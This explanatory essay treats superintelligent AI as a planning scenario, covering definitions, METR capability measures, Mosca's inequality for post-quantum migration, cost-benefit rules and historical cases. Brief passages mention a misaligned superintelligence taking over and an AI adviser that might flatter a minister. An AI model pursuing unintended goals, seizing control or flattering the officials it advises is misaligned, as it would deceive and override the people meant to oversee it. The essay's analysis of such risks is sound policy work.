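# Superintelligent AI as a planning scenario: when to prepare for capabilities that do not yet exist

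## What a superintelligence scenario is and why planners use one

In June 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible futures. In one of them, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI at that level or beyond is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. No such system exists as of December 2026. A superintelligence scenario is a coherent account of a future in which one exists, written to help people think through decisions they face now. Governments, think tanks, AI companies and forecasters all produce these scenarios. This work is part of foresight, the structured study of several possible futures, and a scenario need not be assigned a probability.

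### Definitions

The idea of superintelligence predates the term. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and machines would soon far exceed human ability. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

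In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In his account, it could think as people do but much faster, consist of very many ordinary minds working together, or think better than any person at any speed. These possibilities would pose different problems for planners. A million fast copies of a competent lawyer would overwhelm a court that reads filings by hand, while a single mind that reasons better than any judge would strain the court's ability to tell a good argument from a bad one.

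OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave another definition of superintelligence in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper of policy proposals published in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI uses the term for AI systems that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them.

Good's definition is the broadest, since it covers all intellectual activities. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a superintelligence to be poor at a few things, and OpenAI names no domains. Good and Bostrom both require the AI to outperform people by a wide margin, while OpenAI requires only that it outperform them. But only OpenAI lets the human use AI, which raises the standard the AI must beat. Suppose that on some task the best unaided person scores 60, an AI scores 80, and the person working with that AI scores 90 because the person catches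 some of its errors. The AI then beats the unaided person but loses to the pair. A person with access to the same system can always tie by submitting its answer unchanged, so the AI beats the pair only where the person's changes make the work worse or their slowness counts against them. The test is easier to pass if the person has only last year's AI, and OpenAI's wording does not specify which AI the person gets.

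Retellings of the definition easily omit the clause about assistance. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, told *Fortune* readers that superintelligence is the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) describes it as software that can outperform humans at all kinds of tasks, and notes that it does not currently exist. OpenAI describes the transition as already under way. The last two statements are compatible, since a transition can begin long before its end point exists, but a reader who sees only one of them will get the wrong idea of how near OpenAI thinks superintelligence is.

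Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, instead grades systems by breadth and performance. It classes a general system as "competent" AGI if it does at least as well as half of skilled adults, and as superintelligence if it outperforms everyone. The AI in the UK's scenario falls somewhere between these levels, since it outperforms experts in almost every domain but has a large lead only in some.

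### What AI can do in December 2026

Current AI systems are far ahead of people in some domains where a computer can check the answer, and uneven elsewhere. They have improved quickly in mathematics. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so it could learn from its own attempts. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score, and AI has since solved open problems in research mathematics. The Olympiad contestants worked without AI, so these scores don't show whether AI meets OpenAI's stricter test.

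For software, the best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each AI model that relates the chance of success to the time a task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 it had reached about 12 hours, according to METR figures cited by GO-Science. That is nearly four doublings in eleven months, or about one every three months, though this rate is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. In May, METR warned on its measurements page, *Task-Completion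 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that take people far longer.

A 12-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The figure also does not mean that a model can do everything a professional does in 12 hours. METR explains that its human testers start each task without prior context, like a new hire, and that the tasks are self-contained, with success criteria a program can score. Results also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours,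 always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The lead disappears outside checkable work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives two examples from METR's update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. This is probably because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and that is hard to do when success is vague or takes years to show, as with choosing a research direction. However, METR rates the test designs of newer models as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

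In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also estimated, from its own staff's work, that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates vary widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 35% for launching it and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents also struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can need a lot of correction.

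In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam takes such data as a reason to distrust the benchmark curves altogether. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, while extrapolations from METR's benchmark give lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR bases task length on how long the work takes people new to the code. Naam acknowledges that insiders can work up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. Even a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four, and the messiness of real work is the natural explanation for it.

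Good's loop, in which AI improves AI, also has a partial counterpart. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Naam, METR estimated that the company's own index of AI capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the speed-up by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in spending. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

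So no existing system is a superintelligence under any of the definitions, but AI systems already have several of the abilities a superintelligence would have, and these abilities are arriving one domain at a time.

### Forecasts, scenarios, stress tests and visions

The sentence "by 2030 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" is a forecast if someone asserts it or gives it a probability, and in 2030 anyone can check whether it was right. It becomes a scenario if someone leaves out the probability and works through how the world could get there and what else would then be true. GO-Science, for example, put estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its scenarios. Readers should judge a scenario by whether it is coherent and helps them decide. A stress test places an unchanged policy or institution in that 2030 to see where it fails, much as bank regulators test a bank's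 books against a severe recession that they do not expect. A vision describes a future that its authors want, and they publish it to win others over.

Authors and readers often confuse scenarios with forecasts. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a story about very fast AI progress. It included a chart on which AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam compares the chart with the company data and finds it more than a hundred times too high. That comparison is fair, because a curve with dates on it is a forecast, whatever its label. But the curve's error doesn't make the story useless, since an official who used it to work out which ministry would make which decisions still has that answer.

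Futures researchers also sort futures into possible, plausible, probable and preferred. A possible future is one that might happen, even if it depends on knowledge nobody has yet. A plausible future could happen given how people now understand the world to work, and a probable one is likely on present trends. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Preferred futures depend on what someone values, so they can fall into any of these categories. Much of the quarrel over superintelligence is about which category it belongs in. Given the same measurements, a reader who extends METR's doubling for a few more years will call it probable, while one who expects judgement and messy work to remain hard for AI may grant only that it is possible.

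Scenario planning began in the 1950s with Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Kahn wanted to think about nuclear war between the superpowers, but there were no past cases to extrapolate from. He wrote out sequences of moves, asked what each side would need at every step, and called the result a "scenario", a word he borrowed from theatre and film. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and colleagues at the oil company Shell applied the method to business. In one of their scenarios, the oil-exporting countries forced up the price, so when the price jumped in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about such a world. Much of what the public knows about this success comes from people who worked at Shell, so it is hard to say how much the scenarios contributed. Wack argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that a scenario is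 worth something only if it changes how managers see the world.

### Present futures

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher, develops a similar thought in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*. He works on technology assessment, the study of what new technologies may do to society, and he adopts a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A future present is the state the world will actually be in at, for example, the end of 2035. Nobody today can observe it, deduce it or act on it. A present future is a picture of 2035 that somebody holds now, and it is the only kind of future anyone can study. Such pictures change whenever the present does. For example, GO-Science built its scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and had to update them three years later.

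Grunwald lists the ingredients from which people assemble these pictures. In a superintelligence scenario they look roughly like this:

- Present knowledge, such as the time horizons that METR has measured.
- Estimates that go beyond present knowledge but lean on it, such as the expectation that horizons will keep doubling.
- Values, including views about who should share in the gains and which decisions people should keep for themselves.
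- Conditions that the author holds constant, such as a steady supply of chips and electricity.
- Suppositions that the author simply makes, as when GO-Science assumes no policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against the result.
- Speculation, for example about how a mind more capable than any human would behave.

A reader can use this list to take a scenario apart and see which parts its conclusions depend on most. Two authors may agree on every measurement and still describe different futures because one expects a trend to continue and the other expects it to change. Grunwald would also have the reader consider who built the scenario and for what purpose. OpenAI sells AI, and it matters more if people believe superintelligence is coming. The company itself lists as a risk that the gains could concentrate in a few firms like OpenAI.

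Superintelligence is a construct in this sense, but a construct can still come true. Tomorrow's weather forecast is a construct, and so is the estimate of pupil numbers that a town uses to decide how many schools to build. Some constructs turn out to be empty. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described a molecular assembler, a machine that would build objects atom by atom, and Grunwald thinks later scientific criticism proved it infeasible. Calling superintelligence a construct doesn't settle whether it will be developed, which is a question about AI.

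Planners use superintelligence scenarios to find weaknesses in present institutions, to prepare for superintelligence and to persuade people. An agency that imagines supervising an AI better than all its own experts may notice that it already cannot check the code or proofs that today's systems produce, which is worth knowing even if superintelligence never comes. Preparation is riskier, because money spent specifically on preparing for superintelligence pays off only if something like it arrives, and does so after the preparations are finished. A scenario can persuade people even if the technology it describes never arrives. Drexler's assembler never came any closer to existing, yet Grunwald credits it with considerable influence on public funding of nanotechnology in the United States, including the National Nanotechnology Initiative.

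## Deciding whether an absent capability deserves a plan

A government that has a superintelligence scenario still has to decide whether to spend money on it. Nobody can prepare for every technology that someone has imagined, and the absence of a capability today is weak evidence about the next decade. Four questions, taken in this order, help to decide which capabilities deserve a plan:

1. Could the capability arrive before a preparation started later would be ready?
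2. How large would the harm be, and could anyone undo it?
3. Would waiting bring information that improves the decision?
4. Would the preparation also help in futures where the capability never arrives?

Timing comes first because it can settle whether to start now. If a ministry could buy everything it needs in the six months after the capability came into sight, it has no reason to start now, however bad the harm. Six months is often too short because the lead time (how long a preparation takes from the decision to start until it works) can be years. The harm then determines how much the preparation is worth. Preventing an irreversible harm is worth more because people cannot repair the damage and use what they learned to try again. Waiting also has drawbacks, and less is wasted if the capability never comes when the preparation is useful anyway.

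### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have worked out the timing test most fully. Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which rest on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for solving them on a large enough quantum computer. No such computer exists, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once one is built. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already recording traffic for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

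The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that quantum computers are also thought unable to solve. In 2015 Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gave a rule for when to switch. It uses three quantities:

- X is the number of years that data must stay secret.
- Y is the number of years that migration to the new cryptography takes.
- Z is the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists.

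Suppose an organisation starts migrating today. It sends its last message under the old encryption Y years from now, and that message must stay secret for another X years. If the machine arrives before then, an attacker can read some messages while they still matter. So action is already late if

X + Y > Z.

To have been in time, the organisation needed to start X + Y − Z years ago.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the end of 2026 a hospital group must keep its records secret for 10 years (X), needs 8 years to replace its encryption (Y), and has 12 years until the machine arrives at the end of 2038 (Z). X + Y exceeds Z by 6 years. Records sent by the end of 2028 are safe, because their ten years run out by the time the machine arrives. Records sent from then until the migration ends in 2034 are exposed, which is six years of traffic. If the group migrates in 3 years instead, it exposes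 only the traffic of 2029, so starting late is much better than not starting. But if the machine arrives at the end of 2029, X alone exceeds Z. Records copied back in 2020 are then exposed, and no migration can protect them.

X drops out for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, because nobody can forge one until the machine exists. The condition becomes Y > Z, but Y can still be long. The NSA warns that the components a device uses to check its own software may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A satellite with a 15-year life may have to keep the signature scheme it was launched with.

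Official deadlines follow the same logic. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US federal agencies must protect the keys of their most important systems by the end of 2030 and the signatures by the end of 2031, and should migrate their other systems by 2035. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035. Both timetables are reasonable if Z is 15 years but late if it is three.

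### How the estimates of Z moved

Nobody can observe Z, but engineers can measure part of the distance to an attack. Quantum computers store information in qubits. The physical qubits in the hardware make frequent errors, so a useful machine has to combine many of them into each reliable, "logical" qubit. The number of physical qubits an attack needs is a rough measure of how far away it is.

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that breaking a common form of RSA would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, cut the estimate to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. He kept the 2019 assumptions about the hardware, so the whole twentyfold cut came from better methods of calculation and error correction. If the largest machines doubled in size every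 year, a cut of that size would by itself bring forward the arrival of a machine that can break RSA by more than four years.

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) then lowered the estimate for elliptic-curve cryptography. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, they estimate that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a 256-bit key in minutes, nearly a twentyfold reduction from earlier estimates. They withheld the design of the attack and published a cryptographic proof that they have it, because they think it is now prudent to stop publishing such details. If others do the same, estimates of Z based on public papers will tend to be too long.

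Even lower estimates assume other kinds of hardware. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) lists one design that needs under 100,000 physical qubits for RSA and another, using individual atoms, that needs as few as 10,000. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives 22,593 qubits and about three days, using qubits designed to suppress one kind of error. These counts are not directly comparable with Gidney's, and fewer qubits can mean a slower attack. Babbush and colleagues expect machines built from atoms could break keys that have been public for a long time, but probably could not intercept a payment in the minutes before it is recorded.

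Today's machines have between hundreds and a few thousand physical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Google warned in March 2026 that a code-breaking machine could come as early as 2029 and set that year as the target for its own migration, with interim dates in 2027 and 2028 (Mascellino, 2026, *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*). Specialists disagree widely about the date, but a planner can apply the inequality without settling the disagreement, by judging whether Z is safely longer than X + Y. To conclude that it is, the hospital group would have to be confident that no such machine will exist before 2045.

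### How the early preparation fared

Preparation for the quantum threat to encryption began well before the threat was close. Google has championed the switch to post-quantum encryption since 2015, according to Adkins's *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited candidate schemes in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. By December 2026, 73% of people's browser connections to Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, used post-quantum encryption. But only 18% of origin servers, the machines that hold websites' content, supported it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. A few browser makers can update most of the world's browsers, while thousands of separate organisations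 run the servers. After a decade of work by some of the world's best-resourced companies, the switch is still far from complete.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, published a quantum method, found by its models, for solving some of the mathematical problems behind two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method beats earlier ones only for keys far larger than any in use. A review group of 21 independent cryptographers judged that it falls far short of breaking either standard. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that they advised against delaying the move to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs could break the old cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate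 signature scheme that no production system used.

People who prepared early chose defences that may be weaker than they thought. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* explains that the review group's answer is to combine schemes built on different mathematics, so that an attacker must break both, and to standardise a more diverse set. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now means "agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. An organisation that knows where it uses cryptography and can replace it benefits even if it picked the wrong scheme. It would also benefit if nobody ever built the quantum computer, since an ordinary computer could expose a flaw too.

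### Carrying the inequality over to AI

In the AI version, X is how long something done today remains open to harm. X is long for a hospital that buys control software under a 20-year contract. It is also long for a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because nobody can recall the copies. If nothing done today remains open to harm later, the condition is again Y > Z, meaning preparation takes longer than the capability takes to arrive. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared between those dates, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models that the proposal had lacked.

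Y, the time preparation takes, can't be estimated when the threat is vague. A cryptographer knows that migration means finding every use of the vulnerable algorithms and replacing it. Nobody can list the steps of "preparing for superintelligence", so nobody can say how long they take. Y can be estimated only for a specific measure against a specific harm, such as being able to restore a hospital's records from offline copies within two days of an attack by an AI that finds software flaws faster than staff can fix them.

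Z, the time until the capability arrives, is even harder to estimate for superintelligence. Shor's algorithm defines what a code-breaking quantum computer must do, and new papers estimate how large that computer must be. Superintelligence has no equivalent specification. METR's time horizon is the closest measure to a qubit count, but it is based on software tasks with checkable answers, and nobody knows what horizon would amount to superintelligence, or whether any would. Experts' forecasts for AGI, a lower bar, differ by decades.

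AI can also change both how long preparation takes and how soon the threat arrives. Agents that write and test code could shorten a software migration, while agents that do research could bring the threat closer. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for finishing its post-quantum migration from 2029 to 2027 and gave AI-accelerated research as the reason. AI is much less likely to speed up a treaty negotiation or a parliamentary timetable.

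The inequality is still useful for ranking measures. Suppose a government needs four years to train a corps of AI inspectors, three to pass a law on emergency powers and six months to sign a contract for backup computing. Suppose it also expects to notice a dangerous capability two years before it arrives. It can leave the contract until the warning comes, but it has to start work on the training and the law before any warning. These figures are invented, but officials can estimate the real ones far better than they can estimate Z.

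### The break-even probability

Once a measure passes the timing test, its cost matters. A simple rule is to prepare if

p × L > C,

where C is the cost of the preparation, L is the loss it would avoid and p is the probability that it does avoid it. As an illustration, suppose that a plan costs $100 million and would avoid a loss of $50 billion. It breaks even when p is 100 million divided by 50 billion, or 0.2%. At one chance in 500 the plan is worth its cost.

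The probability p should be the chance that the plan prevents the harm, but planners can easily use the chance that the capability arrives instead. The capability must also cause the harm, and the plan must be ready and work. Suppose a planner estimates a 5% chance that the capability arrives within the plan's lifetime, a 10% chance that it then causes this particular harm, and a 20% chance that the plan prevents it. The combined probability is 0.1%. For a $50 billion harm, the expected saving is $50 million, so a plan that costs more than that loses money, even if it looked like an obvious bargain at 5%.

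Benefits in other futures can make a plan worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. If the same plan would bring $60 million of ordinary benefits whatever happens, such as fewer successful cyberattacks by people, its net cost falls to $40 million and its break-even probability to 0.08%. The plan is then worthwhile at a probability of 0.1%.

The same method can show whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a government is considering the original plan, without the side benefits, and a $5 million study would show within a year whether p is 0.4% or zero. The chance that it is 0.4% is one in four, so the average is still 0.1%. If the government waits for the study, it spends the $100 million only if p is 0.4%, in which case the plan saves $200 million on average. Its expected gain is a quarter of the $100 million difference, less the cost of the study, or $20 million. Acting at once would lose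 $50 million on average. But if starting a year later halves the plan's chance of being ready, the $200 million saving falls to $100 million, which only covers the cost of the plan, and the government loses the $5 million it spent on the study.

### When the loss has no limit

The rule stops working if L is infinite, because any probability above zero then justifies any cost. Some writers treat human extinction as an infinite loss, since it would end every present life and prevent every future one.

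Even a finite figure can have nearly the same effect. If L is 8 billion lives at $10 million each, roughly the value that US agencies place on preventing one death, it comes to $80 quadrillion. A $100 million plan then breaks even at about one chance in 800 million, and a $1 trillion plan at one in 80,000. Nobody can tell a probability of one in 800 million from one a thousand times smaller, so the answer depends on a number that the planner made up. The same arithmetic would also justify a crash programme to build superintelligence sooner, because it might prevent some other extinction, so it doesn't help a planner choose between opposite plans.

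Climate economists had the same problem. Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that a small but stubborn chance of catastrophic warming could swamp every other term in a cost-benefit analysis, and William Nordhaus replied that this holds only under special assumptions, including about how people value near-total ruin. There are several ways to keep the calculation under control:

- Put a ceiling on L and use the same one for pandemics, nuclear accidents and AI. With a ceiling of $1 trillion, a $100 million plan needs a probability of at least one in 10,000.
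- Accept a probability only if someone can set out the steps from the present to the harm and give evidence for each. Leave out anything that rests on "it can't be ruled out".
- Compare plans against the same catastrophe by how much each reduces its probability per dollar. If one plan costs $100 million and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while another costs $20 million and cuts it by 0.05, the cheaper one does two and a half times as much per dollar. L appears on both sides and cancels.
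- Count the harm that the plan itself could do, including the chance that it makes the catastrophe more likely.

A ceiling is a political choice, and people who care a great deal about future generations will think any ceiling is too low. But it at least makes the disagreement public and lets a parliament debate a single number.

### What can be left to later AI

Some preparation may also be pointless because a better AI could do it later, faster and at lower cost. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine the strongest form of this argument, which concludes that people should work only on alignment now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems itself.

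MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a laboratory that searches for drugs by hand helps only until the AI arrives and starts finding far more drugs than the laboratory can. They also expect nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping human preferences to come late in a period of very fast progress, so they see limited value in preparing for either now, beyond having a few people develop expertise.

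But they think many problems cannot wait. Some would arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or a company, and that group would then control a later superintelligence. Other problems can be solved only early. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms may shape how many drones they build later. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials take years to train. Politicians and chief executives may stay in post throughout the critical period.

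The United States and China could agree today that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. This opportunity lasts only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Both options give the same share on average, so the preference depends on the first fifth being worth more than each later fifth. That is plausible for wealth but less so for power, since a government that fears its rival may value dominance above all.

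People can also affect the help they will get from advanced AI. Governments can change procurement rules so that officials can use it when it matters, and developers can decide now whether an AI adviser should flatter a minister or argue back.

This sorting depends on the large assumption that very fast progress is coming. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could compress a century of technological change into a decade, and that this is more likely than not to happen this century. They concede that progress could also stall, but argue that much of the preparation costs little if it proves unnecessary, and that anyone who waits for certainty will be too late. That argument works for training officials or studying the legal status of digital minds. It is harder to defend for their proposal to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would be very expensive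 and so needs its own justification.

### Planning without a date

Others argue that a government can plan without estimating Z. RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set out five national security problems that AGI would raise, without trying to guess whether it would come in a few years, a few decades or never. They predict only that the consequences would be profound enough to justify preparing now. Mitre advises officials to track what AI can do and to give the best models to staff such as cyber operators, so that they can learn the models' strengths and limits. He also warns against a strategy that addresses only one problem. A crash programme to build AGI first might provoke China into a race, while a moratorium might let China pull ahead.

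*Policy makers should plan for superintelligent AI, even if it never happens*, a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article reprinted in TyN Magazine, argues that the possible harm warrants serious attention even if superintelligence is centuries away or never comes, because a head start of hundreds of years might not be enough. It recommends regular surveys of progress, mandatory reports when a developer passes set benchmarks, protection for sites such as biological laboratories and nuclear command systems, and a wider public debate.

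RAND's case is stronger because its measures help with the AI that already exists. A cyber operator who has worked with today's best model will be more useful next year in any scenario. Most of the *Bulletin* article's measures are also useful now, and better laboratory security would be worthwhile even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. But the article treats "even a small chance" as enough reason to act. This is the unlimited loss again, and it gives no guide to how much to spend or when to stop. The article also says that methods for securing today's language models may be largely irrelevant to a later superintelligence, which is an argument for delaying the technical work. The case for planning without a date is therefore strong for measures that are useful anyway, but it cannot show that a costly, specialised measure should start this year.

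### Two past cases

Molecular assemblers did not exist when Eric Drexler, who had proposed them, warned in 1986 that self-copying versions might spread out of control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Wired* that people should give up research in such fields. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found, took a milder approach and published guidelines against building machines that could replicate in the wild.

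No one has built the replicators. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the assembler could not work as Drexler described it, and in 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. That same year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators. Ordinary nanoparticles were already in sunscreens and other products, and the two academies recommended in their 2004 report that these be tested for safety and listed on labels. The European Union later required such labels on cosmetics. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann's critique of ethics based on speculative technology grew out of this period.

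The blinding laser was a much more concrete prospect. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together experts on lasers, eye injuries and law. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser. That October, states agreed a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it. No army has used such weapons on a large scale, but the ban is only part of the reason. It has no inspectors, and it still allows rangefinders and other military lasers that can injure eyes. Blinding lasers were also easier to give up because few commanders badly wanted them and armies had other ways to disable an enemy.

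| Test | Self-replicating assemblers | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|
| Could it arrive before a late start would be ready? | No sign that it could, since nobody had a working assembler | Yes, since weapons were on sale and the talks had taken years |
| Is the harm large and irreversible? | Yes, without limit if the machine were possible | Permanent for each victim, but limited in scale |
| Would waiting bring useful information? | Yes, and the scientific criticism cost little | Not much, since doctors already understood the injury |
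| Does the preparation help in other futures? | Rules on replicators did not, but rules on nanoparticles did | Only a little, though the ban was cheap |

Assemblers pass only the test of harm, which an imagined catastrophe can always pass. Lasers pass the tests of timing and harm, and there was little to learn by waiting. The main difference is that a delegate in 1995 could see the laser weapon, read its range and ask an eye surgeon what it did, while nobody in 2000 could examine an assembler in any similar way.

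These verdicts benefit from hindsight. In 2000 nobody could prove that replicators were impossible, and a small chance of a very large loss deserved some attention. The Foresight Institute's guidelines were a reasonable response even to a remote danger because they required almost no sacrifice. Joy's proposal would have meant giving up decades of research in useful fields, and the case for it depended almost entirely on the size of the imagined harm.

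## Answering the objection that the plan rests on speculation

A plan can pass the tests of timing and cost and still face the more basic objection that the future it responds to is made up. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised this objection in *If and Then* (2007) against ethicists debating nanotechnology and human enhancement, and critics of superintelligence planning still use it.

### How an "if" becomes a "then"

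Nordmann describes a slide in four steps, which his example of research on ageing illustrates:

1. An author names a technology that might become possible, such as a treatment that stops ageing.
2. The author adds a consequence that would matter a great deal. If the treatment existed, people would have to ask whether withholding it amounts to murder.
3. The consequence seems to demand action now, and "would" turns into "will" or "must". Anyone who doubts the research becomes complicit in murder.
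4. By now nobody is asking whether the treatment is coming.

Nordmann calls this the "foreshortening of the conditional". He accepts the second step as a legitimate "if" statement, but he objects that authors then treat the possibility as a fact, which uses up ethical attention that current technology needs.

He contrasts this with climate change, where people first satisfied themselves that the warming was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. When they heard that the Netherlands would be under water if trends continued, they asked whether the trends would continue and what could stop them, rather than starting with an ethics for life under water.

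Some sentences about superintelligence policy are of the kind Nordmann had in mind. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, quotes MacAskill and Moorhouse as writing that "some challenges will arise before superintelligence can help", and that some solutions "need to be started well in advance". With the condition restored, this would read: "If superintelligence arrives, some challenges would arise before it could help, and some solutions would then need an early start." The original wording moves straight to the early start, whereas the conditional version prompts a reader to ask how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might arrive.

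MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for the condition elsewhere in the essay. They estimate that the effective cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, and they argue that business could continue as usual only if the trends behind this growth nearly stopped. The essay as a whole therefore gives the full conditional argument that the sentence abbreviates. The remaining dispute is about whether the trend is good evidence for the condition.

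Nordmann distrusts such trends. One of his examples is a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words with brain signals. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. The draft minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress the devices might match natural speech by 2020. People talk at roughly 150 words, or 750 letters, a minute, which is 150 times the devices' speed in 2006. Two measurements are not enough to show whether the speed would keep multiplying by 20 every four years and match speech around 2013, or keep rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year and take more than 600 years.

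In 2023 a brain implant tested by a team at Stanford University let a woman who had lost her speech to motor neurone disease communicate at 62 words a minute. The minutes were too optimistic, but by much less than a sceptic in 2007 might have expected. Nordmann was right on another point, because the device decodes attempts to speak, not thoughts. METR's time horizons are better evidence because they rest on many more measurements, though only of software tasks.

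### What survives of Nordmann's argument

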